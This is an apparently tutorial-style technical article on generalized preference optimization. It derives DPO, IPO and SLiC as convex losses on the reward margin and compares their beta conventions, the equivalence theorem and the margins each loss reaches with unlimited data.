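# Generalized preference optimization: training language models with convex losses on the reward margin

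## Background: from preference pairs to a reward margin

Generalized preference optimization (GPO) is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model on data that records which of two responses someone preferred. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) named the family in *Generalized Preference Optimization* and gave it a common form that covers three earlier methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC. All the methods compute the same quantity for each pair of responses, but they differ in the loss function, the formula that turns this quantity into a penalty that training is meant to reduce.

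### Preference pairs and the reference policy

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in large amounts of text. At that stage it does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training, with the same next-token loss, on instructions paired with good responses, and the model learns to reply. These examples give the model responses to imitate, but don't show which of two passable answers is better.

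Preference data supply that comparison. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it and picks one. The preferred response is $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected response is $y_l$ (for "loss"). Some annotation interfaces ask how strongly the annotator prefers one response, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce the answer to a binary label before training. The label is relative, so both responses may be correct or both wrong, as Lambert points out. Many pairs now involve no human annotator. A strong model often does the judging. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the developers took the preferred responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion.

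The literature calls the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to a certain prompt, which the notation omits. A model produces text token by token, so the logarithm of $\pi(y)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in $y$, which a program can compute in one pass. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model that the trained one should not drift too far from, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. Public datasets often contain responses from some other model. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced DPO, make a reference policy by first fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone.

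### The two-step method

Before DPO, the usual way to use preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two steps after supervised fine-tuning. First, developers fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, $r(y)$. Fitting it requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model:

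$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The log-odds of the preference equal the difference in score. Training fits the scores that make the recorded choices most likely by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$ over the pairs. This loss depends only on score differences, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

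Giving each response a single score is a strong assumption because it rules out cycles in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences do form such cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons. Tang and colleagues can define their losses without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, but using a single score per response still presupposes some overall ranking.

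In the second step, developers train the policy to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The second term is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the two policies over responses that the trained policy produces. It is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. Its weight is the positive number $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a policy optimized far outside that range will exploit the reward model's errors. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a few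 high-scoring answers.

This step takes the most compute because the model has to generate responses throughout training. Text consists of discrete tokens, so an optimizer cannot differentiate the objective through the sampling. Developers have therefore used reinforcement learning, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is hard to tune and needs several models in memory at once.

### The closed form, and what cancels

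The objective in the second step nevertheless has an exact solution, which researchers knew well before DPO:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Writing both terms of the objective as one average over $\pi$ and substituting this $\pi^*$ gives $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

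Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy assigns them probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With $\beta=10$, it stays close to the reference (0.46, 0.31, 0.23), and with $\beta=0.5$, the third response has probability 0.80. No probability drops to zero, because the reward only reweights the reference probabilities.

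For real text the formula is of little direct use, since $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ responses of a hundred tokens each. Rafailov and colleagues read the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z,$$

and since $Z$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, it disappears from their difference:

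$$r(y_w) - r(y_l) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right].$$

In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, the third response ends at 2.65 times its reference probability and the first at 0.36 times. The logarithms of these factors differ by 2, which matches the difference in reward.

The step loses no generality, because only differences in reward matter here. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ by a constant for each prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. They also show that, under mild conditions, every class of reward functions that differ only in this way contains one of the form $\beta\log[\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$, which they call the *implicit reward*. Any policy with the same support as the reference is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward,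 because substituting that reward into the closed form gives $Z = 1$. A developer can therefore skip the separate reward model and fit the implicit reward to the preference pairs by changing the policy itself.

### The margin

The bracket in the last equation, taken for whatever policy is in training, is the margin:

$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

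The margin $\rho$ measures how far training has shifted probability toward the preferred response, relative to the reference policy. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives the scaled margin $x=\beta\rho$, which is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. Training usually starts from a copy of the reference policy, so every margin starts at zero.

In this example pair, the reference policy assigns a log-probability of −42 to the preferred response and −40 to the rejected one, which are normal values for responses of a few dozen tokens. The table gives three hypothetical outcomes of training.

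| Trained model: log π(y_w) | Trained model: log π(y_l) | Change for y_w | Change for y_l | Margin ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −41 | −43 | +1 | −3 | 4 |
| −44 | −46 | −2 | −6 | 4 |
| −41.5 | −40.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, the preferred response has become more likely and the rejected one less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the scaled margin is 0.4, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a predicted preference of 60%. The second row has the same margin even though *both* responses have become less likely, so any loss that depends only on the margin has the same value for both rows. This drop in both probabilities is common in practice. Lambert describes DPO runs in which both fall but the rejected response's falls further. In the third row, the margin is positive, but the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability. A positive margin means that the model has shifted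 toward the preferred response relative to the reference policy, which may have favored the rejected one.

Computing a margin takes four log-probabilities and no new text. Tang and colleagues call methods of this kind *offline*, meaning that they learn from a fixed dataset rather than from responses the model generates during training. Training then resembles ordinary supervised learning, and a developer can compute the reference log-probabilities once and store them. However, offline methods miss some information. The KL divergence in the original objective is an average over the trained policy's own responses, which an offline method never samples. Raheja and Pochhi add that good responses absent from the dataset provide no training signal, whereas an online method may generate them.

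Offline methods are still widely used. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with them, but judges their results to be slightly worse than those of reinforcement learning.

### Ranking pairs as a classification problem

Fitting rewards to pairs is an instance of binary classification, the task of assigning each input one of two labels. Each input here is a pair of responses in arbitrary order, labeled +1 if the annotator preferred the first and −1 if the second. The prediction is the first response's reward minus the second's, and its sign is the predicted label. If the preferred response is always placed first, the model ranks a pair correctly exactly when $x>0$.

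The obvious loss for this task is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a misranked pair ($x\le 0$) and 0 for a correctly ranked one, so its average is the error rate. But its graph is a step with zero slope on both sides, so gradient methods can't use it to improve the model. Other methods have difficulty too. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) note in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that minimizing the 0-1 loss over a dataset is computationally intractable for many classes of models, and that statisticians therefore minimize a convex substitute.

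A function $f$ is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex functions* defines this by the inequality $f(\theta a+(1-\theta)b)\le\theta f(a)+(1-\theta)f(b)$ for all $a$, $b$ and all $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. The logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-x})$ is convex, and it is the same function as the Bradley-Terry loss $-\log\sigma(x)$ from the reward-fitting step. It falls from 2.13 at $x=-2$ to 0.69 at $x=0$ and 0.13 at $x=2$, and its slope is never zero. When divided by $\log 2$, it is at least as large as the 0-1 loss at every point, so a low average loss guarantees a low error rate.

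Convexity guarantees less for language models than for the classifiers that Bartlett and colleagues considered. With a convex loss, the training problem is convex if the prediction is linear in the adjustable parameters. That holds for a toy policy with one adjustable score per response, but in a neural network the margin depends nonlinearly on the weights, so a convex $f$ no longer rules out poor local minima. Convexity still ensures that, for each pair, the slope of the loss never decreases as the margin grows. The push toward a larger margin can therefore weaken, stop or reverse, but it cannot strengthen.

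Minimizing a substitute for the 0-1 loss also introduces a statistical error. Bartlett and colleagues distinguish this error from those caused by a finite sample and a limited class of models. Their minimal requirement for a substitute, calibration, is that its minimizer has the right sign.

For a classifier the sign is often all that anyone uses. A language model, by contrast, acts on the size of the margin as well. Rearranging the definition gives

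$$\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} = e^{\rho}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},$$

so a margin of 0.1 raises the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about a tenth, and a margin of 4 multiplies them by 55. The 0-1 loss is zero in both cases. Which of these two models a developer ends up with depends, for given data and a given starting model, on the substitute loss, on $\beta$ and on how training proceeds.

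The first two of these overlap. If a loss is lowest at $x=1$, it draws the margin of each pair toward $1/\beta$, which is 10 for $\beta=0.1$ and 1 for $\beta=1$. Changing $\beta$ stretches or compresses the loss along the margin axis, but it cannot give one loss the shape of another. Tang and colleagues found that different losses reached similar peak performance at different values of $\beta$, and Lambert considers the choice among direct methods far less important than the initial model and the data. Neither observation shows what the substitute loss changes in the trained model, or how much of that change a developer can undo by adjusting $\beta$.

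## One objective for DPO, IPO and SLiC

### The recipe

In RLHF, developers fit the reward model with the logistic loss because that loss follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Tang and colleagues begin by relaxing this choice. A developer can fit the reward with any classification loss $f$ applied to the difference in reward, by minimizing

$$R(r)=\mathbb{E}\big[f\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big)\big],$$

where the average runs over the preference pairs. For the policy that is optimal under $r$, the difference in reward equals the scaled margin $\beta\rho$ on every pair. Substituting one for the other removes the reward and leaves a loss on the policy:

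$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta\rho)\big].$$

In this generalized objective, Tang and colleagues require $f$ to be convex, with $f'(0)<0$. Since every margin starts at zero, the second condition means that each pair's loss initially pushes that pair's margin upward. They list six losses from the classification literature, three of which already had counterparts in alignment.

| Loss | $f(x)$, with $x=\beta\rho$ | Origin in classification | Alignment method |
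|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-x})$ | Logistic regression | DPO |
| Squared | $(x-1)^2$ | Least-squares regression | IPO |
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-x)$ | Support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes | SLiC |
| Exponential | $e^{-x}$ | AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers | None |
| Truncated squared | $\max(0,1-x)^2$ | A smooth variant of the hinge | None |
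| Savage | $1/(1+e^{x})^2$ | SavageBoost, designed to resist outliers | None |

The Savage loss is on the list although it isn't convex.

What the choice of $f$ can change during training is easiest to see from the gradient for a single pair:

$$\nabla f(\beta\rho)=\beta f'(x)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big].$$

The bracket doesn't depend on $f$ or the frozen reference policy, so for a given pair and model, all six losses move the parameters along the same line. The loss sets only the size and sign of the step, through $f'(x)$. With $f(x)=-x$, which is convex and decreasing at zero, every pair would keep the same weight throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive objective of this kind, without DPO's weighting, can make a language model degenerate.

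The next table gives the value and slope of the three main losses at three scaled margins. With $\beta=0.1$, these correspond to unscaled margins of 0, 10 and 30.

| $x$ | Logistic: loss | Logistic: slope | Squared: loss | Squared: slope | Hinge: loss | Hinge: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 on the left, 0 on the right |
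| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 4 | +4 | 0 | 0 |

Slopes are mainly comparable within a column, because doubling $f$ doubles its slopes without moving its minimum. At $x=3$, the logistic loss still pushes the margin up, at about a tenth of its initial strength, while the hinge loss no longer pushes it. The squared loss pushes the margin back down, twice as hard as it first pushed it up, even though the model ranks the pair correctly.

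### Three separate derivations

The three methods were originally derived in other ways. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by maximum likelihood, replacing the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta\rho$. Their argument also covers the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two responses. The generalized objective can handle such rankings only if a developer first breaks them into pairs.

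Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, changed the objective itself. They replaced the reward with a function $\Psi$ of the probability that annotators prefer the policy's response $y$ to a response $y'$ from $\mu$, the distribution that produced the dataset:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\text{ preferred to }y')\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

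Here $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average over $y'$ is $r(y)$ minus a constant, so the objective of RLHF and DPO is a special case. But log-odds grow without limit as a preference approaches certainty, so they can outweigh any KL penalty. Identity preference optimization (IPO) avoids this by setting $\Psi(q)=q$. The reward of a response then cannot exceed 1, because it is the response's win rate $w(y)$ against $\mu$.

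The closed form for the optimal policy now gives a definite margin for every pair, $[w(y)-w(y')]/\tau$, and IPO fits it by least squares. The difficulty is that a dataset contains single choices and no win rates. Azar and colleagues prove that a label can stand in for the difference in win rates: 1 if the annotator preferred $y$, and 0 otherwise. When $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $\mu$, the swap changes the expected loss only by a constant. Each recorded pair then counts twice, once in each order, and completing the square gives

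$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(\rho-\tfrac1\tau\big)^2+\rho^2\Big]=\Big(\rho-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2+\tfrac{1}{4\tau^2}.$$

So the familiar target of $1/(2\tau)$ is halfway between a target of $1/\tau$ for one order and zero for the other. An example shows why single labels are enough. Suppose $\mu$ produces two responses equally often and 80% of annotators prefer the first. The first response is compared with a copy of itself half the time and wins half of those comparisons, so its overall win rate is 0.65. The second response's win rate is 0.35, so the optimal margin is $0.3/\tau$. In the dataset, 80% of the comparisons between the two have a target of $0.5/\tau$ for the first response's margin over the second, and 20% have a target of $-0.5/\tau$. These targets average to the optimal margin of $0.3/\tau$.

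SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration, began without human preferences. Its first version ranked a model's own outputs by their similarity to a target text. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, put human preferences in place of the similarity measure and trained summarization models with

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi(y_w)+\log\pi(y_l)\big)-\lambda\log\pi(y_{\text{target}}).$$

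The first term is a hinge on the raw log-probabilities, with a required gap of $\delta$. The second, with weight $\lambda$, is the supervised fine-tuning loss on a target text. It keeps the model near its starting point and, unlike a KL penalty, doesn't require a second copy of the weights in memory.

The original SLiC loss differs from the hinge in the table in two ways. It includes a supervised term, which the generalized objective omits, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, and its hinge has no reference policy. Let $d=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$ be the difference between the reference policy's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses. In terms of the margin, the original hinge is then $\max(0,\delta-d-\rho)$, so the required margin, $\delta-d$, varies from pair to pair, whereas the hinge in the table requires $1/\beta$ of every pair. Zhao and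 colleagues set $\delta=1$, so for the pair in the background section, with reference log-probabilities of −42 and −40, the model has to reach a margin of 3. If the two numbers were reversed, the loss would be zero from the start and the model would learn nothing from the pair.

That version came a few months later, from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. They described DPO as logistic regression on preference data and SLiC as almost a support vector machine, and they added the reference ratio to make the hinge loss a true counterpart of DPO. They also dropped the supervised term because they found that it brought no significant improvement. In Tang and colleagues' paper and most later comparisons of losses, "SLiC" means this normalized hinge loss.

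The generalized objective also takes the preference pairs as given, while their source was a central concern in both SLiC papers. Zhao and colleagues trained one model directly on human comparisons of other systems' summaries, and another on its own sampled summaries, ordered by a separate ranking model. With the same loss, the first model beat human-written summaries 83% of the time and the second 86%. The gap is weak evidence that the second method is better, because the ranking model that labeled the second model's training pairs also judged the results. The two runs differed more in stability. Training directly on the human comparisons made the summaries longer and longer, and the researchers had to pick a checkpoint before they became too long.

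### Converting between conventions for β

Azar and colleagues' loss is the squared loss of the table in other units:

$$\Big(\rho-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2=\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\,(2\tau\rho-1)^2.$$

The factor in front does not move the minimum, so the two losses agree when $\beta=2\tau$. The minimum is at a margin of 5 when $\tau=0.1$ and at 10 when Tang and colleagues' $\beta$ is 0.1.

The letter a paper uses doesn't show which of these applies. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) keeps $\tau$. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses the same loss with $\beta$ in place of $\tau$. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses $(\beta\rho-\tfrac12)^2$, which is lowest at the same margin, $1/(2\beta)$. In the last two papers, $\beta$ is half of what Tang and colleagues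 would call $\beta$.

Software can hide the difference by using one parameter for all three losses. The loss code in the documentation of Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, does this with `beta`, which defaults to 0.1. At that value, the hinge loss becomes flat at a margin of 10, while the squared loss is lowest at 5. Comparing the three losses at `beta = 0.1` therefore means using 0.1 for DPO and SLiC but 0.2 for IPO in Tang and colleagues' units.

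A larger discrepancy can come from whether a program sums or averages log-probabilities. In the documentation for version 0.9.4 of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, an open-source training tool, the IPO loss averages them over the tokens of a response, while the DPO loss sums them. For two responses of 200 tokens each, averaging divides the margin by 200, so a target of 5 on the averaged scale corresponds to 1,000 on the summed scale. The same page describes IPO's `beta` as the reciprocal of the target gap, without the factor of two.

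Papers that use the hinge loss also differ in what they call $\beta$. Since $\max(0,\delta-\rho)=\delta\max(0,1-\rho/\delta)$, a required margin $\delta$ corresponds to $\beta=1/\delta$. Zhao and colleagues use $\beta$ for the required margin when they report their settings, so raising their $\beta$ has the opposite effect to raising $\beta$ in the other papers. Liu and colleagues use $\beta$, set to 0.5, to govern how they sample responses for the training pairs, and a separate $\gamma$, set to 0.05, to multiply the margin inside the loss. Their $\gamma$ corresponds to $\beta$ in the table.

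The constant in front of a loss can affect how fast training begins. Azar and colleagues multiply their IPO loss by $\tau$. For $\tau=0.1$, the initial slope with respect to $\rho$ is −1 with this factor and −10 without it, while Tang and colleagues' form with the matching $\beta=0.2$ has a slope of −0.4. All three losses have their minimum at a margin of 5, but plain gradient descent with the same learning rate would begin 25 times faster with a slope of −10 than with a slope of −0.4. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale gradients by their recent size, largely cancel the effect of the constant.

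A factor of two in $\beta$ matters little if a comparison tries many values of $\beta$ for each loss, but if it uses one shared value, the result may reflect the convention more than the loss. Tang and colleagues also propose matching $\beta$ across losses using each loss's curvature at zero, but this is an approximation for small margins.

### The equivalence theorem

The recipe replaces a reward with a policy, which requires a proof that the substitution doesn't change the result. For a reward $r$, $\pi_r$ denotes the policy that maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Tang and colleagues prove that any policy that globally minimizes $L$ is $\pi_r$ for some reward $r$ that globally minimizes $R$. Direct training therefore ends at the same policy as fitting a reward with the loss $f$ and then optimizing against it.

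The proof translates in both directions.

1. Take any reward $r$. On every pair, the scaled margin of $\pi_r$ equals $r(y_w)-r(y_l)$, so $L(\pi_r)=R(r)$.
2. Take any policy $\pi$ with the same support as the reference, and let $r_\pi(y)=\beta\log[\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ be its implicit reward. Its reward differences are the scaled margins of $\pi$, so $R(r_\pi)=L(\pi)$. The optimal policy for $r_\pi$ is $\pi$ itself.
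3. Let $\pi^*$ minimize $L$. For every reward $r$, $R(r_{\pi^*})=L(\pi^*)\le L(\pi_r)=R(r)$. So $r_{\pi^*}$ minimizes $R$, and by step 2 $\pi^*$ is its regularized optimum.

The same steps in reverse show that if $r^*$ minimizes $R$, then $\pi_{r^*}$ minimizes $L$.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of $f$, so it also holds for the Savage loss. It doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model either. Azar and colleagues had already proved the logistic case without that assumption, which Rafailov and colleagues used in their original argument.

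The theorem also explains the factor of two between $\beta$ and $\tau$. When both responses in a pair are independent draws from $\mu$, the reward that minimizes the average of $(r(y_w)-r(y_l)-1)^2$ is twice the win rate, up to a constant. Doubling both the reward and the KL weight leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so Tang and colleagues' derivation with $\beta=2\tau$ gives the same policy as Azar and colleagues' with $\tau$.

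The theorem shows that two ways of using the same loss are equivalent. Different losses still generally select different rewards, and therefore different policies. The theorem also does not establish whether the selected reward is a good one.

### Where the conditions fail

The theorem concerns global minima, and no one trains a language model to a global minimum. Tang and colleagues caution that arguments of this type may not hold in practice. Azar and colleagues give a reason why RLHF and DPO could produce different policies. Developers who train a separate reward model usually regularize it, so it underfits the preferences, and its milder rewards keep the policy closer to the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this regularizing effect. Azar and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why RLHF seems more robust, but don't test it on language models. Their argument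 does show that two procedures with the same minimum can behave differently when neither reaches it.

The logistic, exponential and Savage losses have no minimum on some data, because they approach zero as the margin grows but never reach it. If every annotator prefers the same response in a pair, and no other comparison limits the margin, then a larger margin always lowers the loss, so no policy minimizes it. Azar and colleagues therefore state their version of the theorem only for preferences under which a minimizer exists. Cases without one are not unusual, since most datasets contain a single label for each pair. The squared and hinge losses have a minimizer on any finite set of responses.

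Step 1 of the proof also assumes that the network can represent the policy $\pi_r$ for every reward $r$. A network of fixed size cannot represent every distribution over text. When it cannot represent $\pi_r$, direct training aims for the policy with the lowest $L$ among those it can represent, while reinforcement learning aims for the one with the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. These may be different policies.

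A further limit applies even to an unrestricted policy. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a method that gives each response one score can't fit every pattern of preferences, because score differences around any three responses add up to zero. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. Both log-odds are 1, so a model that fits them exactly must predict log-odds of 2 for A over C, which is 88%. If the true figure is also 73%, no policy can match all three, even though the ranking is consistent. The theorem still holds because rewards and policies share this restriction, but the restriction qualifies the statement in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that IPO can model non-transitive preferences. IPO's objective makes sense for cyclic preferences, but the trained policy's margins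 still add up to zero around the cycle.

The least realistic condition is that the data cover the responses. Azar and colleagues illustrate it with three responses, a uniform reference policy and a dataset that compares only the first two. The loss then fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of those two responses. If the best ratio is 2 to 1, the policies (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) all minimize the loss. The last puts nearly all its probability on a response that no annotator has seen. The theorem still holds here, but it does little to narrow down the policy, because each of these policies is optimal for some loss-minimizing reward. Those rewards differ in the value they give to the third response, which the data contain no information about.

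For the squared loss, Azar and colleagues prove that the solution is unique when the dataset's distribution and the reference policy give positive probability to the same responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) states IPO's equivalence for the case where both distributions give every response some probability. Text has too many possible responses for any dataset to come close to covering them all. How the probabilities of responses outside the dataset change depends on the starting model, how the network generalizes and when training stops.

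This freedom also allows both responses in a pair to become less likely while their margin grows, with the lost probability going to text that appears in no pair. A supervised term like the one in the original SLiC loss counters this by directly raising the probability of particular texts, which no choice of $f$ can do. Such terms are still used alongside the margin losses. For example, the current version of Hugging Face's trainer lets developers add a supervised loss on the preferred responses to the DPO loss, with a separate weight for each.

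## Exact theory: what each loss recovers from unlimited data

Training a policy with a loss $f$ gives the policy that is optimal for a reward fitted with the same $f$, by the equivalence theorem, but the theorem does not specify that reward. A short calculation identifies it if we assume that annotators have compared every pair of responses an unlimited number of times and that the model can give each pair any margin. Neither assumption holds for a language model, but together they separate the effect of the loss from the effects of scarce data and a limited network.

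### The minimizer for a single pair

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and let $x$ be the scaled margin of A over B. When an annotator picks A, the loss is $f(x)$. When an annotator picks B, the margin of the chosen response is $-x$, so the loss is $f(-x)$. The expected loss is therefore

$$C_p(x)=p\,f(x)+(1-p)\,f(-x),$$

and the population minimizer is the $x$ that makes it smallest. Where $f$ is differentiable, setting the derivative to zero gives $p\,f'(x)=(1-p)\,f'(-x)$. At that point the votes for A push the margin up exactly as hard as the votes for B push it down.

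For the logistic loss, $f'(x)=-1/(1+e^{x})$, and the condition reduces to $e^{x}=p/(1-p)$. The minimizer is the log-odds of the preference. For the exponential loss, the condition is $p\,e^{-x}=(1-p)\,e^{x}$, so $e^{2x}=p/(1-p)$ and the minimizer is half the log-odds. For the squared loss, multiplying out gives

$$p(x-1)^2+(1-p)(x+1)^2=\big(x-(2p-1)\big)^2+4p(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $x=2p-1$. The truncated squared loss has the same minimizer, because the two losses are equal for all $x\le 1$ and $2p-1$ always lies between −1 and 1.

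The hinge loss needs a separate argument because of its corner. Between −1 and 1, its expected value is $1-(2p-1)x$, a line that slopes down toward the majority's choice. Beyond 1, only the votes for B add to the expected loss, and their contribution grows with $x$. The minimum is therefore at $x=1$ for any majority for A and at $x=-1$ for any majority for B. If the votes are evenly split, every value between −1 and 1 is equally good.

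The Savage loss is $(1-q)^2$, where $q=\sigma(x)$ is the model's predicted preference probability. Its expected value, $p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$, is lowest at $q=p$, so it has the same minimizer as the logistic loss even though it is not convex. The table gives all six minimizers as unscaled margins $\rho=x/\beta$ at $\beta=0.1$.

| Loss | Minimizer $x$ | $\rho$ at $p=0.6$ | $\rho$ at $p=0.9$ | $\rho$ at $p=0.99$ |
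|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 4.1 | 22 | 46 |
| Savage | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 4.1 | 22 | 46 |
| Exponential | $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 2.0 | 11 | 23 |
| Squared (IPO) | $2p-1$ | 2 | 8 | 9.8 |
| Truncated squared | $2p-1$ | 2 | 8 | 9.8 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | $\pm1$, with the majority | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All the losses give the margin the same sign, but Tang and colleagues note in an appendix that its size can differ drastically, and the size determines how far the policy moves. For example, the pair from the background section has reference log-probabilities of −42 and −40, so the reference policy makes the first response 7.4 times less likely than the second. If 60% of annotators prefer the first response, minimizing the DPO loss makes it 7.8 times more likely than the second, minimizing the IPO loss makes the two equally likely, and minimizing the hinge loss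 makes the first about 3,000 times more likely.

Of the losses in the table, the hinge loss gives the largest margin when opinion is nearly evenly split, and the logistic loss gives the largest when opinion is nearly unanimous.

### What β can match

Since $\beta$ only rescales the margins, the exponential loss at $\beta=0.1$ recovers exactly what the logistic loss recovers at $\beta=0.2$, and the Savage and logistic losses agree at every $\beta$. With unlimited data, a developer who tunes $\beta$ can get the same results from any of these three losses. Likewise, the squared and truncated squared losses give the same results as each other.

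Tuning $\beta$ does not remove the difference between these groups. If a developer lowers IPO's $\beta$ to 0.049, a pair with a 60% majority gets the same margin as under DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. But a pair with a 90% majority gets a margin of 16, compared with DPO's 22, and one with a 99% majority gets 20, compared with 46. A single factor aligns the two curves near an even split, where both are almost straight, but not for strong majorities. A hinge loss matched in the same way gives every pair a margin of 4.1.

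The three shapes lie on one scale. Bartlett and colleagues work out the minimizer for the losses $|1-x|^k$ with $k>1$, which include the squared loss at $k=2$ and, at $k=5$, the loss behind a boosting algorithm called ARC-X4:

$$x=\frac{p^{1/(k-1)}-(1-p)^{1/(k-1)}}{p^{1/(k-1)}+(1-p)^{1/(k-1)}}.$$

As $k$ falls toward 1, this approaches the hinge loss's step from −1 to 1. As $k$ grows, it approaches a multiple of the log-odds for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Losses on this scale can be compared by the ratio of the margin at a 90% majority to the margin at a 60% majority. This ratio is 1 for the hinge loss, 2.5 at $k=1.5$, 4 for the squared loss, 5.3 at $k=5$ and 5.4 for the log-odds. It depends on the loss but not on $\beta$.

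The preference probability can also be recovered from most of these minimizers. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, showed that minimizing a convex substitute for the 0-1 loss generally amounts to estimating the probability of each class. If $x$ is the minimizing margin, the estimate is $\sigma(x)$ for DPO and $(1+x)/2$ for IPO. The hinge loss is an exception, because a margin of 1 minimizes it whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

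### Which losses get the sign right

The agreement in sign extends beyond these six examples. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every $p$ other than one half, restricting $x$ to zero or the wrong sign strictly raises the infimum of the expected loss. The definition doesn't refer to a minimizer because some losses have none. They prove that a convex loss $f$ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and $f'(0)<0$.

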